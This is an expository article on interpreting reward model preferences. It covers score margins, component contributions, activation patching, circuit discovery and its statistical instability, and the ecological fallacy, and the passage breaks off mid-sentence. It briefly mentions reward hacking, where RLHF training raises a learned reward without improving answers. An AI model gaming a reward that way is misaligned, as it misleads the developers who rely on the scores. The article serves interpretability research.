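# Individual versus population explanations of reward model preferences

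## What does a reward model compute when it prefers one answer?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

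No person needs to look at the answers in the last step. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an open recipe from Amazon for turning a 106-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. The final training stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied every reward. The language model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because a learned reward is easy to exploit. Training can raise the score without making the answers any better, a failure called reward hacking.

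A flaw in the scores can therefore become a flaw in the language model, and researchers have begun to study what inside reward models produces the scores. They usually measure parts of the network over hundreds of pairs of answers and report an average or a ranking. But a developer looking at one bad score wants to know what produced it for that particular pair.

### Scores come from comparisons

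The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. To get from choices to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

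Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ small on average, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and about 3 when it trails by 3.

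The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Since both answers in a training pair share a prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the penalty either. A negative score is therefore not bad in itself. When Chang and colleagues ran their reward model over existing datasets, rejected answers in one of them averaged 12.08, while chosen answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. They warn against comparing the two averages because the scores have no common zero.

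What calls for explanation, then, is a gap. Number the preference pairs $i = 1, 2, \dots$ and write the margin of pair $i$ as

$$m_i = r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the reward model scores higher. The plus sign goes by the model's score and not by the human label. The two disagree whenever the model gets a pair wrong, and those may well be the pairs that somebody wants explained.

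Some newer reward models write out a judgment in words instead of returning only a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that score-only models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but models that write judgments improved more with size. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), the single score remains standard in RLHF, though it reduces many different preferences to one number. A single score is convenient for interpretability because it can be split into parts.

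### The margin as a sum of contributions

Most reward models begin as language models of the transformer type. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, the MLP sublayer transforms each token's vector on its own, and both add their output to the stream. To make a reward model, developers attach a small linear head that turns the final vector at the last token into a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, writes this as

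$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b.$$

The vector $h(x,y)$ is the final residual stream at the last token. The reward vector $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. To compute $w^\top h$, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. In one of the models Nadaf studied, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, each list has 4,096 entries.

Since every sublayer only adds to the stream, $h$ is a sum. Let $a_0$ be the vector the last token starts with and $a_k$ the output of sublayer $k$ at that token. Putting the sum into the formula for the score, and subtracting one answer's score from the other's, gives

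$$m_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k(i), \qquad c_k(i) = w^\top\big[a_k(x_i,y_i^+) - a_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

The number $c_k(i)$ is the contribution of component $k$ to the margin of pair $i$. The constant $b$ cancels. With 32 layers, $K$ is 64, so the margin is the sum of 65 contributions, some of which may be negative.

The formula leaves out the rescaling that a transformer applies to $h$ before the head. The transformer divides $h$ by a measure of its overall size, which differs between the two answers. Nadaf folds this rescaling into $w$ to keep the algebra simple. Dividing each answer's components by the size the network computed for that answer keeps the sum exact. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this for an ordinary language model. The result is only an accounting of the score, because every component helped set the size that the method holds fixed.

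Components can also be smaller than sublayers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate an activation (the numbers a component outputs) as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can name. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained such a dictionary on reward models, with 16,384 features and at most 64 active at once. If the dictionary covers the final residual stream, feature $j$ adds roughly $f_j \, w^\top d_j$ to a score, where $d_j$ is its dictionary vector and $f_j$ its activation on that text. This is approximate because the dictionary never reconstructs the stream perfectly. Since $w^\top d_j$ is the same for every text, even a feature that lines up closely with the reward vector contributes nothing to a margin if it is equally active on both answers.

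### What changes when a component changes

A component's contribution is one term in the sum that the network actually computed. It doesn't show what the score would have been without the component, because later layers take the component's output as part of their input. Researchers measure that with activation patching, in which they run the network, replace one component's activation with a value from elsewhere, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish several forms of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and Nadaf applies three of them to preference pairs.

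In noising, the network processes the preferred answer while one component receives the activation it had on the other answer. If the score falls, the original activation was necessary for keeping the score where it was. Denoising goes the opposite way, from the preferred answer into the run on the other one, and tests whether the component's activation is sufficient to raise the lower score. Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros and needs no second answer, at the price of putting the network into states it may never meet in normal use. All three fit one definition of the component effect:

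$$e_k(i) = m_i - m_i\big[\mathrm{do}(A_k = \tilde{A}_k)\big].$$

$A_k$ is the activation of component $k$ across the tokens that the patch covers, $\tilde{A}_k$ is the replacement, and "do" is the notation of causal inference for setting a quantity by hand instead of observing it. The effect is the fall in the margin. In noising only the preferred answer's run changes, so the effect comes to

$$e_k(i) = r(x_i,y_i^+) - r\big(x_i,y_i^+ \mid \mathrm{do}(A_k = A_k(x_i,y_i^-))\big).$$

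The size of an effect is undefined until the replacement is specified. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much this choice matters using a toy network whose output needs two earlier components. Noising either component breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still in the wrong state. They also stress that patching traces whatever differs between the two inputs. On a preference pair, a component that behaves identically on both answers has a noising effect of zero, even if the network relies on it heavily for both.

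A component's contribution and its effect can differ on the same pair. Suppose a reward model has two components that matter, A and a later one, B, and we measure what each adds to the score. On the preferred answer, whenever A's output drops, B's output rises by 70% of the drop.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, untouched | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other answer, untouched | 1 | 1 | 2 |
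| Preferred answer, A overwritten with its value from the other answer | 1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The margin between the two answers is 5 − 2 = 3. A contributes 4 − 1 = 3 and B contributes 0, so the contributions add up to the margin. Overwriting A lowers the margin only to 2.1, an effect of 0.9. Noising B has no effect because B's activation is the same on both answers. The effects therefore add up to 0.9, less than the margin of 3.

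The 70% figure comes from McGrath and colleagues, who ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about that share of what was lost. Their model was not a reward model, but Nadaf reports that contributions also predicted patching effects poorly in two reward models. Compensation by later layers is one form of redundancy, which raises its own problems for explaining single outcomes.

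A component can also have a large effect when its contribution is zero. An early component, for example, may add nothing along the reward vector but still supply information that later layers need. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers did great damage, although those layers had almost no direct influence on the output.

At the end of the network, the two measures should nearly agree. Only the rescaling and the head follow the last MLP sublayer, so noising it at the last token has to remove roughly its contribution. This provides a check on patching methods. Nadaf's patcher copies activations position by position, only at positions that both texts have. When the preferred answer is longer, the copying stops before its last token, so patching the last MLP sublayer has no effect. This zero effect is due to where the patch ended and is not evidence that the sublayer contributed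 nothing.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually go beyond single components to study circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that they credit with carrying out some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation on a specific task or dataset, and allows its parts to depend on the input. The paper's circuits consist of single neurons in the MLP sublayers, and are about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

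Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's output, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues replace the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average over a dataset, then compute the model's output. They average this output over the dataset and also compute the full model's average output. From both averages they subtract a baseline, the output when every component is set to its average activation, and then they divide the first result by the second.

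Faithfulness is a ratio of two averages, so it can hide differences between pairs. Suppose the full model gives two pairs a margin of 4 each, the circuit alone gives them 2 and 6, and the baseline is zero. Faithfulness is then 1, even though the circuit gives half the full model's margin on one pair and one and a half times that margin on the other. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the ratio for a single pair of inputs, which shows such differences. But the circuit they evaluate still comes from component scores averaged over many samples.

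An explanation that holds across a dataset may not hold for a single case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful on any particular prompt, within the same tolerance. This is correct if the tolerance holds for every prompt separately. If it holds only on average, the two pairs above are a counterexample.

### Two sentences that sound alike

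Shi and colleagues wanted to know which features of a reward model have to do with safety. They gave each feature $j$ the score

$$s_j = \frac{H_j^+ - H_j^-}{H_j^+ + H_j^- + C},$$

where $H_j^+$ is the feature's total activation over all the chosen answers in a dataset of safety comparisons, $H_j^-$ its total over the rejected ones, and $C$ a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. From the top of this ranking they kept 32 features that a language model, GPT-4o, rated as clearly about safety. They describe the method as revealing "explicit semantic factors driving reward predictions".

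A reader could fairly summarise such a finding as "this component drives preferences for safe answers", which is a claim about a distribution of pairs. If the reward model scores a polite refusal above a harmful reply, saying that the same feature "drove this preference" is a claim about $m_i$ for one value of $i$. The feature may have been inactive on both of these answers, with its high $s_j$ coming entirely from other pairs. Conversely, a feature that favours the chosen answer on half the pairs and the rejected answer on the other half has an $s_j$ near zero, but may still have supplied most of the margin on this pair.

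The word "drives" needs support even in the first sentence, because the score $s_j$ compares activations and doesn't measure a contribution or an effect. Shi and colleagues also flipped the labels on the training pairs that their safety features ranked highest, trained new reward models on the altered data, and saw safety performance drop. This is good evidence that the features pick out training data that matter for safety, but it doesn't show what would happen to a margin in the original model if one of the features were absent.

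The individual in the second sentence is a pair of answers, not a person. Work on differences between annotators is about individual people. For example, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward direction for a whole population and a deviation for each user.

A researcher could in principle test the second sentence directly, by inspecting the network and rerunning the same pair with any component altered. The obstacle is computing time. By Nadaf's figures, computing all the contributions for one pair takes about ten seconds on a single A100 graphics processor, while noising all 64 sublayers takes about half an hour. For 200 pairs, that is a little over half an hour compared with roughly 100 hours.

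## What does an average over many preference pairs measure?

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of every component on each of a few hundred preference pairs. The result is a table with a row for each component and a column for each pair. The table is too big to read, so the researcher reduces each row to one number, sorts the components by that number and reports the top ones. The information lost in these steps affects what a reader can conclude about a single pair.

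### From a table of scores to one circuit

Filling in the table exactly takes a fresh run of the network for each component on each pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Many studies therefore estimate effects by attribution patching, which uses a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. For a margin the estimate is

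$$\hat e_k(i) = (A_k - \tilde A_k)^\top \, \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial A_k}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every component at once. The formula assumes that the margin changes linearly as the activation goes from $A_k$ to its replacement $\tilde A_k$, and it fails where the change is nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues give the example of an attention weight near its maximum. Small changes to its inputs barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full replacement would change the weight a lot.

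The next step is to average each row. The last step is selection, which Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe as the neglected half of the pipeline. Circuit studies often score edges, the connections between components. A common algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards, adding the top-ranked edges that feed the components it has already chosen. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) builds circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges this way, then prunes any edges that lead nowhere.

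That paper ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs the task better, but it would drop components that matter because they push against the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking by absolute value can select too many of these opposing edges, and the circuit then misrepresents the model. They reserve a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The right share differs between models and tasks, so it has to be tuned.

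In this pipeline the absolute value comes after averaging. Taking it before averaging gives a different number.

### One example, four summaries

Take 100 preference pairs, each with a margin of 3, and three components:

- A has an effect of +2 on 50 pairs and −2 on the other 50.
- B has an effect of +0.5 on every pair.
- C has an effect of +10 on five pairs and 0 on the rest.

| Component | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Median | Pairs on which its absolute effect is largest | Preferences reversed by removing it |
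|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Removing A leaves a margin of 1 or 5, and removing B leaves 2.5. Removing C leaves the margin at 3 on 95 pairs and takes it to −7 on the other five, where the reward model would now prefer the other answer. (An effect can exceed the margin because effects need not add up to it.)

The signed mean is how much the average margin falls when the component is removed from every pair. Removing either B or C alone would lower the average margin from 3 to 2.5, while removing A would leave it at 3. The signed mean is the right measure for someone who cares about the average margin, but it doesn't show how the effect is spread over the pairs, which is why B and C tie.

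A's signed mean of zero is compatible with perfectly regular behaviour, because an effect is positive when the component supports the answer the reward model preferred and negative when it supports the other. A component that always gave the longer answer 2 extra points would produce exactly A's row on a dataset where the reward model preferred the longer answer half the time.

Averaging absolute values ranks A first, with four times the score of B or C. The average discards direction, so it doesn't show whether A supports the model's preferences or works against them. Estimation error also inflates it, because unbiased errors tend to cancel in a signed mean but not in a mean of absolute values. A component with no effect, measured with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, would have a mean absolute value of about 0.8.

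The median limits the influence of a few extreme values, but C's entire effect comes from such values. C's median would still be zero if C affected 49 pairs instead of five. A's median is fragile, since one additional pair with an effect of +2 would move it from 0 to 2.

It is also common to count how often a component ranks near the top. Nadaf ranks a reward model's components on each of 200 pairs by the absolute size of their contributions, then reports how many times each component makes the top ten. This count reflects size only through rank and ignores sign, so a component that opposes the preferred answer on every pair can still make the top ten every time.

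The count also depends on how many of the largest effects on each pair are listed. If only the largest is listed, C is counted on five pairs and B on none. If the two largest are listed, B is counted on 95 pairs and C on five, although no effect has changed.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits from such counts for six tasks and five language models. They listed the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept every unit that appeared on at least half of the lists. When the units were attention heads and MLP sublayers, the resulting circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single example's list. When they were single neurons, it covered 3.9%. With the same counting rule, a model can therefore appear to reuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. Units that appear often also aren't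 necessarily important. On a Boolean logic task, the shared heads and sublayers recurred reliably, yet removing them did little more damage than removing randomly chosen ones.

Filling in the last column of the table requires each pair's margin as well as the effects, because removing component $k$ reverses the preference on pair $i$ when $e_k(i) > m_i$. If the five pairs on which C acts had margins of 12, removing C would reverse no preferences. If some of the pairs that A supports had margins of 1, removing A would reverse those.

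C is an invented component, but similar ones exist. Kramár and colleagues studied a language model on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to". They found a few components that responded only to one particular name. Such a component has a sizeable effect on some prompts but looks unimportant when its effect is averaged over all prompts. Kramár and colleagues comment that this "may or may not be desirable", depending on the researcher's goal. It is plainly undesirable for someone asking about one of the prompts that the component affects.

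### When effects cancel

Kramár and colleagues also propose a measure of how much a signed mean hides, the cancellation ratio. In the notation for preference pairs it is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i e_k(i)\right|}{\sum_i |e_k(i)|}.$$

The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when positive and negative effects cancel completely. It is 1 − 0/200 = 1 for A and 1 − 50/50 = 0 for both B and C. If A had supported the preferred answer on 75 pairs and opposed it on 25, its ratio would be 0.5. The ratio therefore detects the cancellation in A but not the concentration of C's effects in five pairs, because those effects all have the same sign. The standard deviation is 0 for B and about 2.2 for C, so it distinguishes the two.

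Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation on 120 IOI prompt pairs, so their fast estimate takes absolute values before averaging. Their definition of a component's true importance, however, takes the absolute value after averaging. With perfect gradients, A would have an importance of 0 by the definition and 2 by the estimate meant to approximate it.

Nikankin and colleagues found further evidence of this by computing average edge scores on ten samples of data and looking for edges whose average was positive in some samples and negative in others. The sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The share of edges with effects of both signs on individual inputs must be at least as large, because an edge whose effect always had the same sign could not have averages of opposite sign.

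They treat a changing sign as a possible symptom of noise and filter out the edges that show it. They draw ten new datasets from the original one with replacement, compute an edge's mean score on each, and keep the edge if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96 \, \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lies clearly on one side of zero. Here $\mu_e$ is the average of the ten means and $\sigma_e$ their standard deviation. The filter is looser than it looks. The standard deviation of resampled means already estimates the uncertainty of the mean, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. Passing the filter also says nothing about consistency across inputs. With enough data, an edge that has an effect of +2 on 60% of inputs and −2 on 40% will pass easily.

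The filter apparently discarded some edges that contribute to the full model's behavior, which is a reason to doubt that the edges with unstable signs were mere noise. On validation data, the filter improved the benchmark's measure of task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six it made the circuit match the full model less closely.

Effects can also cancel within a single input. Gradient methods score each edge at each token, and researchers often start by summing these scores over the tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) compared two rankings of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI. The first summed absolute scores over tokens and examples, so nothing could cancel. The second summed signed scores over tokens before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings.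 Rankings made with the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Summing over tokens can also place an edge with a small effect at many tokens above an edge with a large effect at one.

Cancellation across tokens is a slightly different problem from cancellation across pairs. Suppose a component adds 3 points to a score through one token and subtracts 3 through another, and the two effects add. Replacing the component at both tokens would leave the score unchanged, so zero is the correct effect for the component as a whole, though it hides how the component works. By contrast, component A's effects of +2 and −2 occur in different pairs, so they don't cancel within any score, and the average of zero is not its effect on any of the 100 pairs.

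Haklay and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring each position separately. To compare texts of different lengths, they label each stretch of text by its role, such as the subject of the sentence. This works for prompts that follow a template. Two free-form answers to the same question share much less structure, so the method would be harder to use on preference pairs.

### How much effects vary, and how much of that is noise

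A, B and C show what could happen. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary in real language models. They start from the observation that an effect is exactly computable once the input and the replacement are fixed. A circuit for a task, by contrast, is supposed to hold for a whole distribution of inputs, so the quantity behind it is an expected value. For preference pairs it would be

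$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,e_k(i)\,],$$

where the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ covers both the pairs and the replacements. Nobody has access to all of $\mathcal{D}$, so researchers estimate $\mu_k$ by the mean over a finite dataset. A selection rule with its own settings then turns the estimated means into a circuit, and a different dataset or rule may give a different circuit.

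The experiments used gpt2-small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject–verb agreement, the model chooses the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any year after 1741 is right.

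Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in gpt2-small for each input on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean, which is a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. The coefficient is 0 for B, about 4.4 for C, and undefined for A, whose mean is zero.

Very different distributions of effects can have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between zero and twice the mean. But the coefficient is also 0.5 for an edge that has no effect on a fifth of the inputs and an equal effect on all the others. In that case, the average is the wrong description for a definite group of inputs, the fifth on which the edge has no effect.

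Méloux and colleagues then repeated the measurement with edge attribution patching, the gradient method applied to edges. The standard deviation now often exceeded the mean. To see what this adds, write the estimate as

$$\hat e_k(i) = e_k(i) + \varepsilon_k(i).$$

Variation in $e_k(i)$ is heterogeneity, meaning that the component has different effects on different inputs. Rerunning the network with the same input and replacement gives the same value. The error $\varepsilon_k(i)$ comes from the gradient approximation, and exact patching removes it.

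The gradient method generally gave smaller means as well as smaller standard deviations, and the means shrank by more, which raised the coefficient of variation. The approximation is therefore biased as well as noisy, and a larger dataset would not remove the bias. The bias also prevents us from isolating the noise by subtracting one variance from the other. If the coefficient doubled from 0.5 to 1, three quarters of the variance would be noise only if the mean had stayed the same and the errors were unrelated to the true effects.

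A larger dataset reduces a third kind of uncertainty, the sampling error of the mean. For $n$ independent inputs whose effects have standard deviation $\sigma$, this error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, it is 5% of the mean for 100 inputs and 0.5% for 10,000. The coefficient stays at 0.5 in both cases, because more data makes the estimate of the average more precise without making the effects vary less from input to input.

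### Unstable circuits

Méloux and colleagues next asked what this variation does to the finished circuit. They used the bootstrap, which means drawing new datasets of the same size from the original with replacement. They drew 100 datasets, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. The mean was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 edges each with that overlap would share about 14. Méloux and colleagues list these averages by model and task:

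| Task | gpt2-small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-Than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

In gpt2-small, the agreement circuit was a single edge under nearly every setting tested, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Excluding that score, the mean overlap is 0.50.

Overlap was higher on newly generated datasets (0.790) and on paraphrased prompts (0.799). They take this to suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular edges. But they paraphrased no agreement prompts, so the averages cover different combinations. On the five combinations common to all three tests, the order is the same, with overlaps of 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. However, for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's prediction differed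 from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and only 15% with new datasets. A gap that large suggests that the datasets differed in more than which examples were drawn.

The aggregation rule mattered at least as much as the data. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, summing the edge scores gave a circuit of 16 edges, and taking their median gave one of 10. Méloux and colleagues report how much each circuit overlaps with the same 28-edge reference circuit, and those overlaps imply that the two share at most three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, so neither is better by this measure of error.

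Selecting edges by a cutoff makes small differences look large. If the cutoff falls between two edges with means of 0.50 and 0.49, a slightly different sample can swap them. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report bootstrap overlap, but acknowledge that a few borderline edges might explain part of their result. Several circuits may also explain the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out.

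Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for that second possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task was copying, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. They kept the task fixed, varied how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Edges found only for one frequency also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a difference in computation, they applied them to small networks trained to follow two different rules, and the tests did detect one.

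Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model computes differently on different inputs, and high overlap is also weak evidence that it computes the same way on all of them. Ranking A, B and C by mean absolute effect will put A first in almost every resample of the 100 pairs, even though A's effect is against the preferred answer on about half of the pairs.

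## When can facts about groups be carried over to individuals?

Component A had an average effect of zero, although its effect was not zero on any of the 100 pairs. Social scientists ran into related trouble long before anyone built a reward model. They had figures for states, counties and precincts, and they wanted to know about the people who lived there. To infer a relation among individuals from a relation among groups is to commit the ecological fallacy. ("Ecological" here refers to data about an environment, such as a county, as opposed to data about its inhabitants.)

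### Robinson's census correlations

The sociologist Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Robinson used 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over to calculate correlations between race and illiteracy for individuals, states, and the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions. The individual correlation measured whether Black people were more likely to be illiterate than white people. The other two measured whether areas with a larger percentage of Black residents had a larger percentage of illiterate residents. Robinson then repeated the calculations with foreign birth in place of race.

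| Unit | Correlation of illiteracy with being Black | Correlation of illiteracy with foreign birth |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| States | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| Divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

The area figures exaggerate a real but weak relation in the first column and reverse the direction of the relation in the second. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had settled mostly in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian later found that some of Robinson's state figures were wrong and corrected −0.53 to −0.46, which still has the opposite sign from the individual correlation.

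Robinson explained that an ecological correlation, which compares groups, uses only the totals from each group's two-by-two table of race and literacy. In New England, for example, 1.1% of people were Black and 3.6% were illiterate. The individual correlation depends on the table's four inner cells, which can vary while the totals stay the same. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot substitute for individual ones.

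Hubert and Wainer, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the point that group facts may not hold for individuals to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. They credit Selvin with naming the fallacy in 1958. Selvin was writing about Durkheim's *Suicide*, which reported higher suicide rates in mostly Protestant regions. This does not establish that Protestants killed themselves more often than others. In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) adds that a group result may fail to describe even the individuals whose data produced it, a warning that applies directly to preference pairs.

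### Between groups and within groups

A short piece of algebra shows how the correlations can disagree. Let each preference pair $i$ have a feature activation $x_i$ and a margin $m_i$, and sort the $n$ pairs into prompt categories $g$ of size $n_g$. Split each deviation from the overall mean in two:

$$x_i - \bar x = (x_i - \bar x_g) + (\bar x_g - \bar x),$$

and likewise for $m_i$. Multiply the two expressions and average over all pairs. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a category's own mean add up to zero within that category. This leaves

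$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,m) = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,(\bar x_g - \bar x)(\bar m_g - \bar m)}_{\text{between categories}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}_g(x,m)}_{\text{within categories}}.$$

Category means determine only the first term. The second can take either sign.

Take three categories, $k = 1, 2, 3$, each with two pairs. In category $k$ the activation and margin are $(k-1,\,k+1)$ for one pair and $(k+1,\,k-1)$ for the other:

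| Category | First pair | Second pair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |

The three category means lie on a rising line, so their correlation is +1. Inside each category, the pair with the higher activation has the lower margin, a correlation of −1. The covariance is 2/3 between categories and −1 within them, for a total of −1/3. Each variable has a variance of 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, so the correlation over all six pairs is (−1/3)/(5/3) = −0.2. A researcher who saw only the three means would conclude that the feature goes with larger margins, although the opposite is true within every category.

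Dividing the identity by the two standard deviations gives the relation that Robinson used:

$$r = \eta_x\eta_m\, r_e + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_m^2)}\; r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation between group means, and $r_w$ is the correlation within groups. The share of a variable's variance that lies between groups is $\eta^2$. In the example, $\eta^2$ is 0.4 for both variables, so $r$ = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

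The formula also explains the inflated correlations in Robinson's first column. If the correlation is 0.2 over all individuals and 0.15 within areas, and a tenth of each variable's variance lies between areas, then the correlation between areas must be 0.65. When little of the variance lies between groups, a small difference between $r$ and $r_w$ implies a large difference between $r$ and $r_e$. Merging small areas into big ones usually lowers the between-area share further, and Robinson gives this as the main reason divisions produced higher correlations than states.

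Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses when the groups are pooled, comes from the same identity. The six pairs above don't show it, because the correlation is negative both within each category (−1) and in the pooled data (−0.2). But if the category means move further apart, to (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), and nothing changes inside the categories, the covariance between categories rises to 8/3 and the pooled correlation becomes 5/11, or about +0.45. A researcher who had data on every pair but ignored the categories would then also get the wrong sign for every category.

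### What totals can establish

Aggregate data do put limits on individuals, and sometimes tight ones. Duncan and Davis showed this in 1953. Suppose a fraction $X$ of a group has some property, and a fraction $T$ of the whole group has some outcome. Let $b$ be the rate of the outcome among members with the property and $w$ the rate among the rest. Then

$$T = Xb + (1-X)w, \qquad \max\!\Big(0, \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\Big) \le b \le \min\!\Big(1, \frac{T}{X}\Big).$$

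The bounds follow from the equation, because $w$ has to lie between 0 and 1. They can be much wider for one subgroup than for another, as in Robinson's figures for New England. The region had 76,000 Black residents, 6,626,000 white residents and 244,000 people who were illiterate. None or all of the Black residents could have been illiterate, or any number in between, so $b$ could be anything from 0% to 100%. But at least 168,000 of the illiterate people must have been white, which puts the white rate between 2.5% and 3.7%. The true rates were 5.3% for Black residents and 3.6% for white residents. The bounds require no assumptions, and they are informative mainly about the subgroup that makes up most of the group.

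To get a single estimate, researchers need an assumption. Goodman proposed one in the same year: $b$ and $w$ are the same in every area. The equation then describes a straight line, and a regression of $T$ on $X$ across areas recovers both rates. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. The rates may differ from area to area, provided that their expected values do not depend on the area's composition or size:

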